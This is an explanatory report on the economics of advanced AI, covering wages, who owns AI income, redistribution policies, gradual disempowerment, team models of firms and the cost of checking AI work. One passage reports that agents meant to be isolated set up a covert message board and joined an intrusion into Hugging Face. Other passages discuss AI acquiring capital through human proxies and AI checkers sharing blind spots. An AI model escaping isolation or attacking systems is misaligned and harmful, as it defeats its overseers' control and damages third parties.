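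Barnett guesses that pay has about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100, while noting that people could still live well on dividends or government support. The 20-year estimate depends largely on AI workers multiplying faster than the factories, roads and other equipment they need, with too little innovation to make up the difference. The physical limits of technology are too distant to explain it.

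## Tracing who owns the AI and who receives the income

If wages fell below the cost of living, people would have to rely on dividends or public support. Whether they received either would depend on who owned the machines and what governments did with the income from them. Growiec and colleagues trace that income in five cases, from AI as a tool to an economy that AI runs for itself.

### Five cases

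The model has three inputs: human cognitive work, AI software, and physical capital, which includes compute and robots. Physical capital complements the other two, because every machine needs a person or an AI system to direct it.

| Case | Bottleneck | Where the income goes | Inequality among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Human cognitive work | Workers and owners of physical capital | Rises, then falls back towards its old level |
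| Partial automation | Human work in the tasks AI cannot do | The same groups, after a longer period of high earnings for AI owners | Rises for longer, then falls back |
| Transformative AI | Compute and robots | Owners of physical capital | Rises until it matches inequality in capital ownership |
| Dual human-AI economy | Compute and robots | Increasingly the AI itself | May fall, because people share a stagnant economy |
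| AI-run economy | Compute and robots, perhaps also energy, land and minerals | The AI; people get what it allows them, possibly nothing | Depends on the AI |

In the first two cases, AI software becomes so plentiful in the long run that its share of income shrinks towards zero, as food's share did. Workers in the remaining human tasks become scarce and well paid. Before then, however, pay can collapse if automation outpaces investment, as Korinek and Suh's model shows.

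In the third case, where AI can do everything, the owners of the software eventually lose out to the owners of the hardware. Owners can copy software onto every available chip, but somebody has to build the chips and robots. AI companies may earn a great deal until hardware becomes the bottleneck.

This result holds only if software keeps growing faster than hardware. If the two grow at the same rate, the split of income between their owners does not change. Growiec and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that machinery and cognitive input grow at the same rate in the long run, which would keep the hardware share from reaching 100 percent.

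Who receives the income also depends on competition between AI companies. A company with the only model good enough for a job could charge hardware owners heavily for using it, even if the model was cheap to copy. The paper describes the AI industry as prone to natural monopoly but leaves monopoly pricing out of its economic model.

Hardware might not stay scarce either. In slides from June 2026, Korinek describes land as the bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution and labour as the bottleneck since. He expects both labour and capital to be reproducible in the age of AI. If robots can build more robots and chips, land and energy may be the resources that stay scarce, and the five-case model includes neither. A scenario that gives everyone shares in data centres could then leave out the owners of land and energy who end up with the most.

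### When outsiders own the machines

Suppose a country produces 100 units of income, of which 30 go to workers and 70 to the owners of capital. If outsiders own half the capital, residents receive 65. The model uses one number for the share of capital income that leaves, so the result is the same whether the outsider is a foreign pension fund or an autonomous AI.

Residents may even become more equal as they lose income. If two workers earn 15 each in wages and one of them also receives 70 from owning all the capital, their incomes are 15 and 85. If outsiders take over the capital, both workers have 15. They are now equal, but the country's income has fallen by 70 percent. Anyone who judges a scenario by an inequality index alone would count this as an improvement.

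Income paid to foreign owners and income that AI keeps for itself are equivalent losses for one country, but not for humanity. Foreign owners' income still reaches people somewhere, whereas income that AI keeps reduces what people have worldwide. The two kinds of owner may also respond differently to a tax. A government can tax a foreign-owned data centre in its territory and negotiate with the owner's government, but it can tax an AI-owned one only while the AI obeys the law.

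AI could come to own capital without seizing it. Growiec and colleagues suggest that managers might hand over authority because competitors were doing so, or that an AI might act through human "puppets" or gain legal rights. Once it had some capital, it could increase its share by saving more than people do. If AI started with 1 percent of all capital and increased its holdings by 18 percent a year, while people consumed most of their returns and increased theirs by 3 percent, AI would own half after about 34 years. People would then have 2.7 times as much capital as at the start, and nobody would have broken a contract. After another 34 years, people would own only 1 percent of the total.

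### Working through the inequality formula

If AI systems do not own capital themselves, the outcome for ordinary people depends on how widely capital is spread. Skill is fairly evenly distributed because each person has only one brain, but families can accumulate capital and pass it down. Economists often measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

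Once the income share of AI software is close to zero, their formula for inequality in what people own is:

Inequality = (πK² × Vk) + (πH² × Vh) + (2 × πK × πH × C)

Here πK and πH are the income shares of capital and human work. Vk and Vh are the variances of the logarithms of people's capital and skill, so doubling a holding counts equally at any level. C is the covariance between the two logarithms, which is positive if highly skilled people tend to own more capital.

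Take a variance of 0.5 for skill and 2 for capital, with a covariance of 0.3. These are illustrative numbers, not estimates. If capital receives 40 percent of income, the formula gives:

(0.16 × 2) + (0.36 × 0.5) + (0.48 × 0.3) ≈ 0.64

In the next table, the capital share rises while everyone's holdings stay the same. The third column expresses the result as the position of a person better off than 84 percent of the population, assuming the logarithms follow a bell curve. In the last column, the variance of capital is halved to 1.

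| Capital share of income | Inequality | Better-off person, compared with the median | Inequality with capital spread more evenly |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 0.64 | 2.2 times | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.94 | 2.6 times | 0.58 |
| 80% | 1.40 | 3.3 times | 0.76 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 4.1 times | 1.00 |

Inequality triples even though nobody has bought or sold anything. Spreading capital more evenly lowers inequality by a quarter when 40 percent of income goes to capital, and by half when all of it does. A policy that looks minor today could therefore be decisive after full automation.

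The formula doesn't work for people who own no capital, because zero has no logarithm. These are the people redistribution is mainly meant to help. Scenario builders can include them by using incomes instead, for which Growiec and colleagues have a separate formula.

### Does an equal payment reduce inequality?

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues state that such a payment does not by itself change inequality, because adding the same amount to every income leaves the variance unchanged. They conclude that its effect on inequality depends on how the government raises the money.

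The paper sets out to measure inequality relative to average income, so inequality stays the same if every income doubles. The claim is true of ordinary variance but wrong by this measure, as an example with two people shows.

| | Incomes | Ordinary variance | Variance relative to average income | Gini coefficient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 20 and 80 | 900 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Each gets 50 from outside | 70 and 130 | 900 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
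| Government takes half of each income | 10 and 40 | 225 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| It then pays each person 25 | 35 and 65 | 225 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Here, a large equal payment from outside cuts relative inequality to a quarter of its starting level and halves the Gini coefficient, which the paper says would be only "slightly affected". A smaller payment would do less.

The last two rows show the opposite of the paper's explanation. After a flat tax, the richer person still has four times as much as the poorer one, and only the equal payment reduces that ratio. The mistake has little effect on the paper's ranking of policies, because the ranking compares taxes and payments in combination. But it matters to a government choosing between them, since even a flat tax would reduce inequality if the proceeds were paid out in equal amounts.

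### Comparing the policies

Universal basic capital gives people a right to part of the income from capital instead of a fixed sum of cash. Its payments grow with the capital stock, but a fixed basic income becomes trivial in a fast-growing economy unless the government raises it. If the economy grew by 18 percent a year, a fixed payment worth 10 percent of average income would fall to less than 2 percent of it after ten years.

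Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate these rights, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. At the extreme, everyone would own an equal share of all capital. A 100 percent capital tax with the revenue paid out equally would produce the same incomes in their model, but the original owners would still control the assets and have a strong incentive to hide them, move them abroad or lobby for smaller payments.

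| Policy | While people's work is essential | Once AI can do all work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income without a growth rule | Helps, then falls behind | Falls behind faster | Voters must defend it in every budget |
| Basic capital | Reduces inequality in ownership and income | Has its largest effect | Obtaining the shares and keeping them spread out |
| Capital or compute tax, paid out equally | Reduces income inequality | Still works if payments follow capital income | Owners can move or avoid the tax |
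| Consumption tax, paid out equally | Reduces inequality less | Weakens if AI uses output for something other than human consumption | Poorer people spend more of their income |
| Token tax, paid out equally | Helps at first | Fades as software's income share shrinks | Software owners can manipulate prices |

In a dual economy, shares in human-owned capital would be claims on a shrinking part of the economy, so only policies that covered AI-owned hardware could keep people's incomes growing as fast as total output. If AI took all the capital and ignored human law, none of these policies would work.

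The token tax would charge for AI use by the token, the small unit of text that models read and write. Growiec and colleagues rate it the least effective of the policies because it falls on plentiful software and misses scarce hardware. That is right for the software income in their model but less convincing for a real tax, because the price of a token also has to cover chips and electricity. A real token tax would therefore fall partly on compute, and the revenue from that part need not fade.

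They also consider selling permits to build compute and robots and giving the revenue to citizens. A government would collect the money before construction, so owners would find the charge harder to avoid than a tax on later profits. A tax on land would also be hard to avoid because nobody can move land abroad, but natural resources have historically accounted for less than 5 percent of income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

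### How redistribution could slow growth

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) separates the normal return to capital, which is the return needed to persuade someone to invest, from rents. Rent is any return above that, such as the extra profit from being the only supplier. Taxing rent does not reduce investment, whereas taxing the normal return discourages people from building more capital.

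The formula behind Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth shows how large that cost could be. After depreciation, a unit of capital there earns 0.40 a year. If the government took half of that permanently, long-run growth would fall to:

(0.20 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.08, or 8 percent

Over 20 years, the economy would become almost 5 times as large instead of 27 times. This is close to the worst case for the tax, because the calculation treats all capital income as normal return. If most AI profit were rent, the same tax would do far less harm. Growiec and colleagues do not specify saving or market power, so their model can rank policies by inequality but cannot show how much each would reduce growth.

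Basic capital has the same problem. If a government took shares from existing companies once and investors believed it would never do so again, new investment would earn as much as before. But if every new company had to hand over half its shares, investors would pay the full cost of a new factory and receive half the profit, as they would under a 50 percent tax.

Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes for the years before full automation. They argue that the base for taxes on pay shrinks as AI takes over work, and that a steady consumption tax does not penalise saving.

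According to *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), AI profits could pay for a basic income worth 11 percent of GDP once AI is five to six times as productive as existing automation, even if no new jobs appear. Raising the public share of those profits from 15 to about 33 percent would halve the productivity required. But the calculation assumes that saving stays constant, so it does not account for the possibility that a higher tax would discourage investment.

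### What governments could introduce and keep

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies on feasibility, durability, and their effects on welfare and people's democratic power. Treating feasibility and durability as separate tests is useful for policies such as unemployment insurance, which many governments already run and could expand quickly, but which is designed to support people only until their next job. Basic capital is hard to introduce but well suited to an economy without jobs.

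One answer is to change policies as conditions change. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes expanded unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches 10 percent. If unemployment rose far beyond any precedent, the company would consider basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or shared equity, though it is less certain about these. But by then the owners of AI would be richer and better able to resist such measures.

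Another Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, recommends building on a negative income tax, in which the government pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone earning $10,000 would receive $7,000. If wages vanished, the scheme would automatically become a basic income for almost everyone without other income. The paper compares 24 policies using an automated system of several agents, so its recommendation is a structured opinion, not a test of any policy in use.

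The evidence on cash payments is more direct. The experiments that Growiec and colleagues review generally found that recipients' well-being improved and they worked only slightly less. These pilots usually gave money to a small group in an economy full of jobs, so they cannot show whether a country could fund payments to everyone or how people would live if work disappeared. Growiec and colleagues write that no country has permanently adopted a basic income. The Marshall Islands, home to tens of thousands of people, started a nationwide scheme in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), a Chinese news site's survey of plans for sharing AI's gains.

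凤凰网 describes a bill from the American senator Bernie Sanders that would make large AI companies put half their equity into a public fund, which would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. For every $1 trillion of company value, that comes to $25 billion, or about $73 per American. An annual payment of $10,000 each would require AI companies worth roughly $136 trillion, so the fund could pay for a basic living only if those companies grew enormously.

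Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a "public benefit fund", subject to shareholder approval. Anthropic would wholly own the fund, which would be a company. The fund's spending might help workers, but people would have no claim to its income, so it would not be basic capital.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests giving everyone a slice of compute to use, sell or donate. He has not settled whether each slice would be a lasting claim on hardware or an allowance for using a particular model. A claim on hardware would resemble basic capital, while an allowance could collapse in value as AI got cheaper. The hedge fund Bridgewater estimates that a 35 percent token tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. At that level, the tax would be a useful early source of money even if Growiec and colleagues are right about the long run.

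### Why governments might stop serving people

All these policies need a government that wants to keep paying people whose work it no longer needs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be new. Governments and companies serve people partly because voters and customers can punish them, and partly because they cannot function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that abuses its people too badly risks strikes, lost revenue and soldiers who refuse to fire on them.

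AI could remove this dependence on human workers one job at a time. A company that gives more decisions to AI may outcompete one that insists on human managers, and a state faces similar pressure from its rivals. These losses of human control reinforce one another, because the owners of a more automated economy can buy political influence and shape public opinion, which makes further automation easier. People could lose control without any AI plotting against them, and by the time they noticed, they might have no means of regaining it.

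Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. The comparison raises a concern about taxing AI capital to fund a basic income, since the government would depend on a few large taxpayers and the public would depend on the government. Widely held capital might be safer, particularly if people could vote their shares, but a fund whose managers answer only to ministers would add little protection.

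Norway is a counterexample among oil states. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Rich democracies also pay pensions to millions of people whose labour they no longer need. But retired people can vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire one day. Nobody has seen whether such promises last when almost nobody's labour is needed. These examples are therefore better evidence for setting up strong institutions early than for expecting them to survive unaided.

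A country could try to keep control by letting AI complete tasks, such as driving a car, but not govern. That rule would prevent an open transfer of power, but it would do less against the gradual process Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it would still let AI draft a budget, assess benefit claims and advise a minister. An official who approves thousands of AI recommendations a day may be unable to judge which ones to refuse, even with the legal power to refuse them.

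### Would property rights survive?

Critics of post-AGI economics complain that its models take property for granted. A share in a data centre is usually a database entry that has value because courts and police will enforce it. If AI changes who controls the courts and police, or makes them unnecessary to the strongest party, the share may lose its value. A model in which people receive dividends forever therefore depends on the political assumption that their ownership will still be enforced.

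Growiec and colleagues explicitly make their dual economy conditional on AI respecting human property, and their policy analysis assumes that people avoid an AI takeover. It is reasonable to build the model on these assumptions because a government needs to know which policies would work if the law held, but that reason does not justify a forecast that drops the condition.

A better reply to the critics is that powerful parties need property rights too. AI companies, and perhaps AI systems with different goals, would benefit from being able to trade and invest without guarding every asset by force. If one of them confiscated human holdings, the others' property might seem less secure. They could lose less by leaving people's property alone than by weakening a rule everyone relies on, especially if people owned only a small part of the economy.

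How well property rights protect people depends on whose property the powerful choose to respect. Confiscation frightens other owners when it looks arbitrary, but a rule that took property only from humans would not threaten AIs. Colonial governments, for example, took land from indigenous people while strictly enforcing property rights among settlers. People would be safer if their holdings were pooled with everyone else's, such as in funds that also held the assets of the most powerful companies, because nobody could then cancel the human claims separately.

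Owners can also lose their income while keeping legal title. A legislature could raise taxes on human-held shares, or a company could issue new shares to insiders until the old ones were almost worthless. Scenario builders can account for these risks by giving each claim a yearly chance of failure. At 1 percent a year, a right to dividends has about a 60 percent chance of lasting 50 years. At 5 percent, the chance is below 8 percent, and a basic capital scheme that looks generous would leave most people without an income within their lifetimes.

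## Working out how firms combine people and AI agents

How soon people would need dividends or public support depends partly on how long firms keep hiring them. Most models of pay compare people with machines one task at a time, but firms hire teams, and a team can perform better than any of its members. *Organizing Intelligence*, by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, works out what happens to jobs and pay when AI agents can join those teams or form their own firms.

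### An economy of coders and writers

The paper begins with an imaginary economy of fourteen people. Each person has scores for coding, writing, and coordination, which is the ability to work well with others.

| Role | People | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence depends on the average coding and writing scores of its members:

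Competence = 2 ÷ (1/average coding + 1/average writing)

The formula treats the two skills as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so a firm that codes very well but writes badly gets little done. A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, when working alone, as does a writer with the reverse scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5.

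Imas, Koh and Legg call this gain "mosaic intelligence". It also raises pay. Coders earn 1.49 times the cost of running one copy of the AI when they can only work with other coders, and 4.13 times that cost once writers join them, although their coding is no better than before.

Suppose an AI scores 4 on both skills and 0.78 on coordination. It is more than twice as competent as any of the fourteen people working alone. But every copy has the same strengths and weaknesses, so a firm of copies still has a competence of 4. By the paper's formulas, a firm of seven copies produces 11.7 units per copy, while a firm of three coders, three writers and a coordinator produces 13.0 per person. A test that scored people and AI one at a time would rank the AI first and would not show the human team's advantage.

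That advantage depends on there being only one type of AI. If a company could combine a model that scores 9 at coding with another that scores 9 at writing, it would have a varied team that it could copy without limit. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually develop specialised roles. The project is a reason to doubt that only people can gain from working in varied teams, although specialised roles are not the same as different abilities.

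### Competence and coordination

Competence determines how much each worker produces in a firm of a given size. Coordination determines how large the firm can grow before extra workers make everyone less productive. Members of a bigger firm can specialise more, but they also spend more time in meetings, lose information when they hand work over, and drift towards goals of their own. The example combines these effects in one formula, where m is the number of workers:

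Output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(coordination − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of coordinating, which keeps rising as long as coordination is below 1. Output per worker therefore peaks at:

Best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

| Average coordination in the firm | Best number of workers |
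|---:|---:|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.78 | 7 |
| 0.97 | about 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

Competence does not appear in this formula, so more skilled workers make a firm more productive without making it larger. With coordination of 0.75, twelve coders and writers produce 165.3 units in two firms of six but only 158.9 in a single firm of twelve. A firm of 57 would need everyone to coordinate as well as the two coordinators do.

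Adding one coordinator to a team of six specialists raises the team's average coordination to 0.78 and its output from 82.7 to 91.0. The coordinator earns 2.41, more than three times what they could earn working alone, despite having the lowest test scores in the economy.

Once coordination passes 1, growth raises a firm's output per worker instead of lowering it. At 0.95, doubling the size of an already large firm lowers output per worker by about 3.4 percent. At 1.05, each of the next two doublings raises it by about 3.5 percent. The biggest firm then has the lowest costs, and in a large enough market it can undercut all its competitors. Imas, Koh and Legg call AI above this threshold "supercooperative".

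People are unlikely to reach the threshold because their attention is limited and they have their own careers to look after. AI might reach it, because copies of a model share the same knowledge, can hand over their complete working state, and can all pursue the same objective. Even then, Imas, Koh and Legg expect regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI providers to make it harder for one firm to take over.

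### Where people work under four kinds of AI

The example has two markets. In the large one, buyers take any amount at a price of 0.30, or at a lower price if competition pushes it down. In the niche market, buyers want no more than 200 units, which limits how far a firm can grow. People will work for any wage above 0.25, a quarter of the cost of an AI copy.

| Kind of AI | Abilities | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
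|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least as good as the average person working alone; coordination below 1 | All work in the large market | All work in the large market |
| Supercompetent AI | Better than everyone at coding and writing; coordination no higher than 1 | Work in balanced teams in the niche market | Work with AI in the large market |
| Supercooperative AI | Coordination above 1; not better than the best person at every task | All work in the niche market | Some lose their jobs |
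| Superintelligence | Better than everyone at everything; coordination above 1 | Work in the niche market | All lose their jobs |

The minimal AGI in the example has a competence of 1.69 and coordination of 0.78, the averages for the fourteen people. By the formula, a firm of seven copies makes about 4.9 units per copy, so each unit costs about 0.20. Competition lowers the price in the large market from 0.30 to that level. Human teams are still far more productive and everyone keeps their job, but their output now sells for about a third less. Specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, losses that unemployment figures would not show.

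Supercompetent AI reverses the order of pay. Coordinators now earn more than specialists, 0.48 against 0.39, because they make increasingly capable AI copies more productive. Both groups are much worse off than before AI.

Employment holds up this well largely because people will work for such low pay. With superintelligence, specialists keep their jobs only because they are cheap compared with the compute that would replace them, which is the comparative advantage argument again. *Organizing Intelligence* covers AI that has just become superintelligent and does not address what would happen to these jobs if the AI improved further.

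Imas, Koh and Legg chose the fourteen people, their scores and the prices to show how the mechanism works, not to estimate real values, and they repeatedly say that their scenarios are not forecasts. The example shows that pay can fall by 30 percent without job losses, but it gives no reason to expect a fall of that size in any real economy.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

The paper next raises the lowest pay people will accept to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. People can now lose their jobs in two ways.

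In the first case, the AI coordinates well (0.96), and its coding and writing scores rise from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces its specialists, whose number falls from the equivalent of 4.58 workers to none by the time those scores reach about 3.30.

In the second, the AI's scores stay at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. Employment doesn't change until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI firms become cheaper than human ones and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. At that point, an AI firm makes 13.7 units per copy and a human team 13.8 per person, so the AI's better coordination almost exactly makes up for its lower competence. Coding and writing benchmarks would not have helped anyone predict the job losses, because the AI's scores on them never changed.

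People can also lose their jobs while they still coordinate better than AI. In another of the paper's examples, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, and people will work for no less than 60 percent of the cost of an AI copy. Firms stop employing people when:

0.5 + (human coordination − AI coordination) × ln(1 + best size of an AI-only firm) ≤ 0.6

The 0.5 is a person's productivity at a task relative to AI. The second term is the value of a person's advantage in coordination, which matters more in larger firms. With human coordination at 0.95 and AI coordination at 0.80, the left side is about 0.64 and people keep their jobs. When AI coordination reaches about 0.88, the left side falls to 0.60 and firms stop hiring people, even though people still coordinate better than AI.

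A rise in human coordinators' pay is weak evidence that AI will keep complementing them. As AI improves, firms may grow, which makes good coordinators more valuable, so their pay can rise before further progress lowers it. If the number of people and AI copies in each firm stayed the same, coordinators' pay would fall from the start.

### How well AI agents coordinate

*Organizing Intelligence* places today's AI well below the threshold of 1. Its evidence includes a study by Cemri and colleagues (2025), in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. It also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order, and that uncoordinated groups could amplify errors 17-fold.

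The most useful evidence for the model comes from measurements by the philosopher Toby Ord. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that ten times as many agents achieve only as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens. In the model, that is a coordination score of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, lower than the coders' 0.75. Using the example's formula, the best AI firm would have two to four agents.

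Ord's measure leaves out speed, the main reason to use many agents. A group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent but could in theory finish in half the time. A company facing a deadline might pay for the extra tokens. Imas, Koh and Legg acknowledge that the measure probably understates the value of AI teams.

Later results have superseded the more pessimistic findings from 2025. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. This took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In September, dozens of agents running an earlier model had taken 11 days to produce the first such proof.

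The second run was about nine times as fast, but it used roughly 10 to 40 times as many agents and a newer model. Large teams of agents can clearly do difficult work together, but the speed gained per agent seems to have fallen, so the result is not evidence that coordination has passed 1. Formal proofs are also unusually suited to teamwork, because the computer rejects a faulty step before other agents can build on it.

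Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that AI agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with clear requests and clear results, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with separate goals and no hierarchy. A firm's departments are often more like such peers than like tools.

Experts disagree about how quickly this will change. The management scholar Ethan Mollick had expected that people would have to design how agents are organised, much as they design companies, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) he concludes that he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work itself. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that large groups of agents will make AI dramatically more capable. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown,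 cited in *Organizing Intelligence*, attributes less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents working for longer.

One of the paper's examples of poor coordination could also be read as an example of effective coordination. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared file store and turned it into a message board. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had failed to do their assigned tasks, but they worked together to carry out the intrusion. The paper's model uses a single score for how well agents communicate and how far they share the firm's goals. A real company would need to measure the two separately, because agents that communicate well but pursue the wrong goal could do more damage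 than agents that cannot work together at all.

Data on firms fit the view that AI is still better at individual tasks than at coordination. Start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people and have flatter hierarchies than comparable young firms, according to research cited in *Organizing Intelligence*. But founders who build around AI may have wanted a small company anyway.

### When checking becomes the scarce input

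*Organizing Intelligence* counts everything a firm makes as output, whether or not anyone has checked it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this leaves out people's capacity to check work, which will soon be the main bottleneck. AI keeps making work cheaper to do, but people have limited time and experience for judging whether it was done properly.

They compare two costs for each task. A firm automates the task if AI can do it for less than a person's wage. It can do so safely only if checking the result also fits within its budget. In their model, that cost is:

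Cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial": AI writes a short piece of code that someone can test in seconds | "Runaway risk": an AI fund earns steady profits by taking hidden risks that could ruin it |
| Expensive to automate | "Human artisan": people do the work and others can judge it | "Pure tacit": people do the work and nobody can easily judge it |

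More compute makes more tasks cheap to automate but doesn't shorten the wait for their results. As AI improves, tasks therefore move into the runaway-risk group unless checking improves too.

Automation can also make checking more expensive. People learn to judge legal contracts or computer code well by spending years writing them. In the model, an economy's long-run stock of experience is proportional to the routine work people do plus any time they spend practising in simulations. If AI takes over half the routine work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles. Firms that stop hiring beginners save money today but may later have nobody who can supervise their AI. Experts' corrections also become training data for the systems that replace them, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse".

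More training solves only part of the problem. If experts' pay rises faster than their experience, each check costs more when a more experienced person does it, even though that person works faster.

The damage from unchecked work depends on how much of it there is and how far AI has strayed from what people want:

Harmful output = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × amount of AI work

Alignment is a score between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.9, AI does 100 units of work, and people check 20 of them. Harmful output is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 100, or 8 units. If AI work grows tenfold and people still check only 20 units, harmful output rises about twelvefold, to 98 units, even though alignment is still 0.9.

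Catalini and colleagues describe a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars but much of it fails to do what people wanted, and people discover the faults only when something breaks. Software might pass every test and still contain a security hole, or a tutoring program might please students by giving them the answers. In an "Augmented Economy", people's ability to check AI's work grows along with AI. People set the goals, machines do the work, and people judge the results and take responsibility for them.

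Competition alone may not produce the better outcome. A firm that skips a check keeps the savings but often bears only part of the harm, so it checks too little. Making firms liable for the damage would give them a reason to spend more on checks. Firms might then compete to sell results they were willing to insure, which would favour large companies that could afford the claims.

This theory and the coder-and-writer model lead to different views of the same firm. A giant company run by supercooperative AI is the cheapest producer in *Organizing Intelligence*. Catalini and colleagues would regard it as part of a hollow economy if nobody could tell whether its products did what customers wanted. A scenario that reports a surge in output should therefore state how much of it someone has checked, and how.

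People could not watch every agent in such a firm. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, guesses that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and proposes outlawing large swarms. At ten agents per supervisor, the Fermat project's 1,000 agents would have needed 100 supervisors. But nobody had to follow every agent to know that the finished proof was sound, because a computer could check it.

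### Could AI do the checking?

AI checkers would be cheap, and their cost would keep falling as compute grew, but they may miss the same mistakes as the AI that did the work. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 tasks. A checker that misses one mistake in ten would let 1 faulty task through. A checker with training similar to the AI's might accept the same wrong answers, miss eight in ten, and let 8 through. In both cases the firm could truthfully report that it had checked everything.

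Catalini and colleagues include this danger as a penalty that greatly speeds up alignment drift when one AI system checks another. They assume the penalty is large and do not estimate it. Its real size would depend on how similar the two systems were. A checker from another developer might therefore do better, but models trained on much the same text could still share mistakes.

When a human check would be too expensive, the fair comparison is between AI checking and no checking at all. Even the poor checker above reduces the number of bad jobs from 10 to 8. But checking can do harm if it makes the firm overconfident and the firm gives AI more work. With 125 jobs instead of 100, the firm would be back to 10 bad ones, so in this example AI checking does harm if it leads the firm to expand AI work by more than a quarter.

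Some work can be checked without trusting the checker's judgement. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of mathematical proofs and protein folding, where confirming an answer is much easier than finding it. A proof checker is a program that applies fixed rules, so it does not share an AI model's blind spots. People still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted proved, but this takes far less time than reading the proof.

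For most other work, people could audit a random sample of what the AI checker approves. About 8 in 100 jobs approved by the poor checker would be bad, compared with about 1 in 100 for the good one, so a few hundred audits would be enough to tell the two checkers apart. This works only if an expert can recognise a bad job by examining it. If an AI advises a company on a ten-year strategy, neither an expert nor another AI may be able to tell whether the advice was good until years after the company has acted on it.

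## Checking the experiments on people working and bargaining with AI

Many firms pair AI with a person, hoping that each will catch mistakes the other misses. Experiments can test whether such pairs do better work. They can also test whether people and AI pass up chances to gain at each other's expense, which is closer to bargaining than to teamwork.

### Two tests for a human-AI team

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish *augmentation*, where a human-AI team does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, where it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is enough where the law requires a person to make the decision. An employer who is free to use the AI alone needs synergy, because if the AI does better by itself than the team, including a person lowers the quality of the work and adds a wage.

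Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (augmentation), which puts the average team ahead of about 74 percent of solo workers. But the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, so on average they did not show synergy.

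The result depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

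Teams did worse when they had to choose among fixed options. They seemed to do better when they created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Explaining the AI's answer to people made no significant difference.

These averages are now mostly of historical interest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories.

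### Trials with language models

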